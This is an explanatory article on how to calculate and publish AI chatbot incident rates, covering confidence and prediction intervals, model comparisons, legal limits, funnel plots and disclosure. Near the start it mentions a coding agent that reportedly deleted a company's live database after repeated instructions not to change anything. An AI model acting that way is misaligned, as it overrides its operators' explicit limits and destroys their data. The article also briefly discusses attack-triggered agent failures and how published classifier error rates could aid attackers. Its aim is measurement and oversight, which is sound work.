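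The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Actual harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of those for assistants. Autonomy may well increase the risk, but the registry isn't evidence of this, because real-world failures make up a much larger share of the records for autonomous agents.

A registry is more useful for finding failures that a developer hasn't yet tried to count. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. An attacker triggers the failure in every test, but the registry contains 92 failures that happened without one. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

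## Which interval each decision needs, and what to publish

The right interval for an incident rate depends on how the rate will be used. The table lists five common decisions, the quantity that matters for each, and the interval that covers that quantity.

| Decision | Target | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a past period | Realised rate of that period | Interval for unchecked conversations and classifier error |
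| Comparing two models | Difference between their underlying rates | Confidence interval for the difference |
| Checking a legal limit | Underlying or realised rate, as the rule specifies | Confidence interval for an underlying rate; a count or past-period interval for a realised one |
| Deciding whether a new period is alarming | Realised rate of the new period if nothing has changed | Prediction interval |
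| Planning for incidents to come | Number of incidents in a future batch | Prediction interval, mainly its upper end |

When a company reports last week's incident rate, the interval only has to account for the conversations the company didn't check and its classifier's mistakes. Variation between weeks doesn't belong in the interval, because last week's incidents happened whether or not the week was typical.

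### Comparing two models

Comparing two models' incident rates requires a confidence interval for the difference, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Suppose model A produces 50 incidents in 100,000 conversations and model B produces 75 in another 100,000. Their 95% confidence intervals, 38 to 66 and 60 to 94 per 100,000, overlap. The difference is 25 per 100,000 with a standard error of √(50 + 75), or 11.2, so its 95% interval is 3 to 47.

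Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether the rates differ. It adds the two margins of error together, but independent errors rarely both reach their full margin in opposite directions. If both rates have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for independent samples that p is about 0.05 when the intervals overlap by roughly half of one margin of error, and about 0.01 when they just touch.

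When both models answer the same prompts, the samples are no longer independent and the comparison becomes more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each prompt. Suppose 40 prompts produce an incident from both models, 10 only from A and 35 only from B. The totals are still 50 and 75, but the 40 shared incidents cancel out. The standard error falls to √(10 + 35), or 6.7, and the interval narrows to between 12 and 38.

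Comparing models on live traffic needs more care because the underlying rate can change from week to week. If it varies with a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000, two high-traffic weeks of the same model can easily differ by 40 per 100,000. A company that compares this week's new model with last week's old one may therefore mistake the effect of a news event for a difference between the models. Running both models in the same weeks and assigning users to them at random avoids most of this problem.

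Comparing more models also makes false differences more likely. If five equally safe models are tested on separate samples, the ten pairwise comparisons at the 5% level will produce at least one "significant" difference about 29% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction to every pair, including those the user might prefer not to report. With ten pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to any number of models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance.

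Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. A developer would need about 860,000 separate conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per 100,000.

### A limit of 60 per 100,000

Suppose a law sets a limit of 60 incidents per 100,000 conversations, and a developer's long-run rate is 50. Whether the developer complies depends on which rate the law limits.

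If the underlying rate is stable at 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations and the limit is 60, a batch of 10,000 conversations has five incidents on average and exceeds the limit if it has seven or more. About 24% of batches will do so by chance. The share falls to about 7% for batches of 100,000 and to practically zero for batches of ten million. But if the underlying rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000, about 25% of even the largest batches will exceed the limit.

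The two percentages are almost the same, but they need different responses. The small batches over the limit were just as safe as the others. In the large batches over the limit, the chatbot really did produce incidents more often that week, and more users encountered them.

Both cases violate a limit on the realised rate. To keep violations to at most one batch in 20, the developer would have to lower its long-run rate to about 33 per 100,000 for the small batches or 35 for the large, variable ones. A single incident in a customer's 1,000 conversations is a rate of 100 per 100,000, so the law would in effect ban incidents for a customer of that size.

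A limit on the underlying rate avoids penalizing anyone for chance variation, but the law must then say who bears the burden of proof. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* addresses this problem for pollution at hazardous-waste sites, where it tests a confidence limit against a fixed standard. In compliance monitoring, the test starts by assuming that the true level is no higher than the standard, so showing a violation requires a lower confidence limit above the standard. In corrective action, the test starts by assuming that the true level exceeds the standard, so showing that the site is clean requires an upper confidence limit below it.

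With 50 incidents in 100,000 conversations, the developer's interval of 38 to 66 includes 60, so the data show neither a violation nor compliance. If the rate is stable, the developer would need about 230,000 conversations at the same observed rate to bring the upper limit down to 60. If the rate varies, the developer needs more weeks of data. The 12 complete weeks in the earlier example gave an interval of ±9.5 for the long-run average, which puts the upper limit at 59.5, so the developer just passes. With 11 such weeks it would just fail, however many conversations each week contained.

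Even "underlying rate" is ambiguous when the rate varies, because the rate can average 50 over the long run and still exceed 60 in a quarter of all weeks. The law would have to specify which rate it means, the period, the confidence required and, for a realised rate, the smallest batch it covers.

### Fifty small deployers

Suppose 50 companies each use the chatbot for 2,000 conversations a month, all with the same underlying rate of 50 incidents per 100,000. Each would average one incident a month. By chance, about 18 companies will report none, 18 will report one, nine will report two, and four will report three or more. A league table would show those four with rates of at least 150 per 100,000 and 18 others with rates of zero. The next month, mostly different companies would be at the top and bottom.

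In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, Spiegelhalter (2005) recommended a chart that makes such rankings unnecessary. A funnel plot of the 50 companies would show each one's rate on the vertical axis and its number of conversations on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the target, such as the overall average. Control limits above and below it show how far a company's rate could stray by chance if its underlying rate equalled the target. The limits narrow as the number of conversations grows, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

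The table shows the upper limits for a target of 50 per 100,000. Analysts commonly use 95% limits as a warning and 99.8% limits as an alarm.

| Conversations | Expected incidents | Above the 95% limits from | Above the 99.8% limits from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 4 incidents (200 per 100,000) | 6 incidents (300) |
| 10,000 | 5 | 11 incidents (110) | 14 incidents (140) |
| 100,000 | 50 | 65 incidents (65) | 74 incidents (74) |
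| 1 million | 500 | about 545 incidents (55) | about 571 incidents (57) |

The companies with three incidents are inside the 95% limits. On average, about one of the 50 will have four or more incidents and cross the upper limit by chance, so crossing it is only a reason to look more closely.

The control limits have to be prediction limits. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, found that hospitals' funnel plots often used confidence intervals instead, although readers interpret the limits as predictions. They calculated how often a hospital with ordinary mortality would fall above the upper 95% limit, which should happen 2.5% of the time. With 50 or fewer expected deaths, the median probability was 2.0% for prediction limits but only 1.2% for "exact" confidence limits. The error is worst for the smallest units. A company with one expected incident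 would cross the prediction limit at four incidents, but the "exact" confidence limit only at six.

Funnel plots can also flag too many units if the limits allow only for chance. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on British heart-treatment data. One method that assumed all hospitals had the same underlying performance flagged several more hospitals than the methods that allowed for real differences. In one dataset of 88 hospitals, those other methods flagged seven between them but agreed on only two. A regulator should therefore choose its method before seeing which units it flags. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines* drew two sets of limits on each chart, one for chance alone and one that allowed for extra variation, so readers could see which clinics'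 status depended on the choice of limits.

### Twelve false alarms a year

OpenAI's forecasting study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. A developer that checks that many categories against 95% prediction intervals every month makes 240 comparisons a year. Even if nothing changes and every interval is accurate, about 12 results a year will fall outside their intervals on average. This average holds even if the categories tend to rise and fall together, though the false alarms would then come in clusters.

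Using 99.8% intervals would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about one every two years, but the developer would miss more real changes. EPA instead combines prediction limits with retesting. If about half of the 12 yearly false alarms are on the high side, requiring a second, independent result above the same upper limit would cut those from about six a year to about 0.15. The developer would still lose some sensitivity, because a real increase that one test catches 80% of the time would exceed the limit in both tests 64% of the time. But it could start investigating after the first result.

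A retest on another sample from the same week shows whether the first sample was unlucky, but only data from a later week can show whether the increase has lasted. The interval does not identify the cause in either case.

### Deterioration inside the limits

A wide prediction interval can hide a lasting rise in the incident rate. With 12 weeks of records and a standard deviation of 15, the interval for next week was 16 to 84 per 100,000. If the long-run rate then rose from 50 to 70, any given week would have only about a 17% chance of exceeding the upper limit. The developer could describe most weekly results as "within the expected range" even though incidents had become 40% more common.

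In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) analysed 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023. Only 12 of the 877 yearly results fell outside the widest limits, but even among results inside the narrow 95% limits, mortality differed systematically between units. For two similar patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically 13% higher in the unit with higher mortality. Some units were in the upper part of the funnel year after year without crossing the widest limits. Termorshuizen and colleagues caution that persistently high mortality does not prove poor care, because their adjustment for how ill patients were is imperfect.

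Checking averages over longer periods, as well as single results, makes a sustained rise easier to detect. In the chatbot example, the 95% prediction interval for the average of the next four weeks is 31 to 69, and the chance of detecting the rise to 70 is about 55%. For an eight-week average, the upper limit is 65 and the chance of detection is about 82%. Longer periods also help small deployers. If a company's expected count doubles from one incident a month to two, a monthly check against the 95% limit has only a 14% chance of detecting the change, compared with 82% for a check on the yearly total.

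A regulator that treats any count within the prediction interval as acceptable would also reward instability, because a developer with an erratic rate gets wider limits and fewer alarms. The regulator could avoid this by requiring the upper prediction limit to stay below a fixed ceiling. In the 12-week example, halving the variation between weeks would lower that limit from 84 to 67 without changing the average, so a developer could meet the ceiling more easily by making its rate more stable. The variation between weeks is also worth publishing.

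### Planning for incidents

Someone who has to handle future incidents needs a prediction interval for how many there will be. Suppose the company has ten million conversations a week and people review every incident. The prediction interval of 16 to 84 per 100,000 means 1,600 to 8,400 incidents next week. If the company planned for the upper end of the confidence interval instead, about 6,000, it would have too few reviewers in roughly a quarter of weeks.

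If leaving an incident unreviewed costs four times as much as having spare capacity for one, the company should have enough capacity 80% of the time, which means planning for about 6,400 incidents rather than 8,400. The right percentile depends on this cost ratio, so a planner benefits from having the whole predictive distribution.

The length of the period matters as much as the size of the batch. Over the year an annual budget covers, good and bad weeks partly cancel out. If the weeks are independent, the 95% prediction interval for the next year's average is about 39 to 61 per 100,000, or 205,000 to 315,000 incidents. This is nearly as narrow as the confidence interval for the long-run average, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 12 weeks of past data.

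### A publication format

A developer cannot know which of these decisions its readers face, but a short set of figures would be enough for all of them. The table uses the eight invented weeks from the earlier example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts and denominators by period | 41, 62, 38, 55, 70, 33, 47 and 54 incidents, each in a random sample of 100,000 conversations from one week |
| Incident definition | A conversation in which the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine |
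| Classifier error rates | Every label is correct in this example |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 41 to 62 per 100,000 |
| 95% prediction interval for a named next batch | 27 to 94 per 100,000, for a random sample of 100,000 conversations from week 9 |

The definition should also fix the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking how many harmful events occur per period among a given group with a given opportunity for harm. In the example, this could be the number of conversations per week that contain a dangerous recommendation, either among all conversations or among only those in which an adult asks about medicines. The second rate could be many times the first for the same chatbot.

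Raw validation counts for the classifier are more useful than percentages. Readers can calculate the uncertainty from "10 false positives among 10,000 harmless conversations, and 90 of 100 incidents flagged", but not from "99.9% specificity". The developer should also publish the flagged share next to the corrected rate, and say which one the prediction interval is for.

The developer should publish the prediction interval and the method behind it before the next batch begins, then report whether the result fell inside. Counting how often results fall inside isn't enough to judge the method, since an interval of 0 to 200 would almost never miss. A common score for 95% intervals takes the width and adds 40 times the distance by which the result missed, so lower is better. If week 9 came in at 70 per 100,000, the interval of 27 to 94 would score 67 and the interval of 0 to 200 would score 200.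 An interval of 35 to 65, which allows only for chance, would score 30 + 40 × 5 = 230.

Developers could still choose convenient batches. Grouping the eight weeks into two-week periods gives 103, 93, 103 and 101 incidents per 200,000 conversations. These counts vary less than chance alone would predict. Starting one week later gives 100, 125 and 80. If a developer reported only the first grouping, its rate would look unusually steady. A fixed calendar prevents this, and weekly counts let readers try other groupings. For comparisons between companies, a regulator should set the calendar and choose the next batch itself.

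Publishing detailed counts also carries risks. A count for one small customer could reveal that a particular employee had a conversation about self-harm, and weekly figures for each attack method would show attackers which methods were working. Hiding all counts below five would protect the 50 small deployers but remove nearly all their data. The developer could instead publish how many companies had zero, one, two, or three or more incidents, without naming them. That is enough to check whether the companies' counts vary more than chance would explain.

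Publishing attack data in broad categories after a delay of a few months would remove much of its immediate value to an attacker. Classifier error rates are more sensitive because attackers can target whatever the classifier detects poorly. A regulator or auditor could receive the validation counts confidentially, and the public report could give a corrected rate with an interval that includes classifier error. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator or auditor for that part of the calculation.

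### How readers interpret each interval

Experiments suggest that publishing a confidence interval alone misleads readers more than publishing both intervals. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a better boulder, which gave them a 57% chance of winning. Some saw a graph with 95% confidence intervals for the average distances, and others saw one with 95% prediction intervals for single slides.

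People who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning with the boulder at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They were willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder instead of 50, although the improved chance was worth only 17.5. The analysis included 1,743 people, after Hofman and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check.

Some participants also read a caption that described both intervals, while the graph showed only one. The gap in what they would pay shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. The remaining gap suggests that a developer should not put the confidence interval in the chart and leave the prediction interval to a footnote.

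Experts make the same mistake. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty in the average often overestimated treatment effects. Graphs that also showed how much individual outcomes varied gave participants a more accurate picture and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the results.

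Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, agreed that people confuse the two kinds of uncertainty but questioned one of the measures in these studies, the chance that a random treated person does better than a random untreated one. That chance can be a poor guide to whether a treatment is worthwhile, because it gives little information about how the treatment would change each person's outcome.

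Similarly, suppose a new chatbot model lowers the long-run incident rate from 50 to 40 per 100,000, and weekly rates have a standard deviation of 15. The new model causes a fifth fewer incidents, but a random high-volume week with it would have a lower rate than a random week with the old model only 68% of the time. Someone choosing between the models needs the interval for the difference in averages, because the spread of single weeks could make a worthwhile improvement look unimportant.

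None of these experiments tested incident rates, and Hofman and colleagues did not settle whether prediction intervals impair readers' understanding of averages. Plain labels should help either way. For the invented weeks, a report could say, "The average rate is probably between 41 and 62. Next week's figure will probably be between 27 and 94."

### When to leave out the prediction interval

A developer can omit the prediction interval if nobody will use the figure to judge or plan for another batch, as in a final report on a withdrawn model. The developer can also omit it if the next batch will be very large and the rate has been stable over several past periods, because the two intervals would then lead to the same decisions. In that case, the developer should still publish the counts by period so that readers can check whether the rate was stable.

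A short record is a weaker excuse, because the developer can still publish the chance-only interval as a minimum. But a range as wide as the one from two weeks of invented data is useless for planning, and Mengesha and colleagues treat declining to give an estimate as a valid finding when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The developer could then write "too few comparable periods to forecast" and say when it expects to have enough. It could do the same after a change so large that no past period is comparable.
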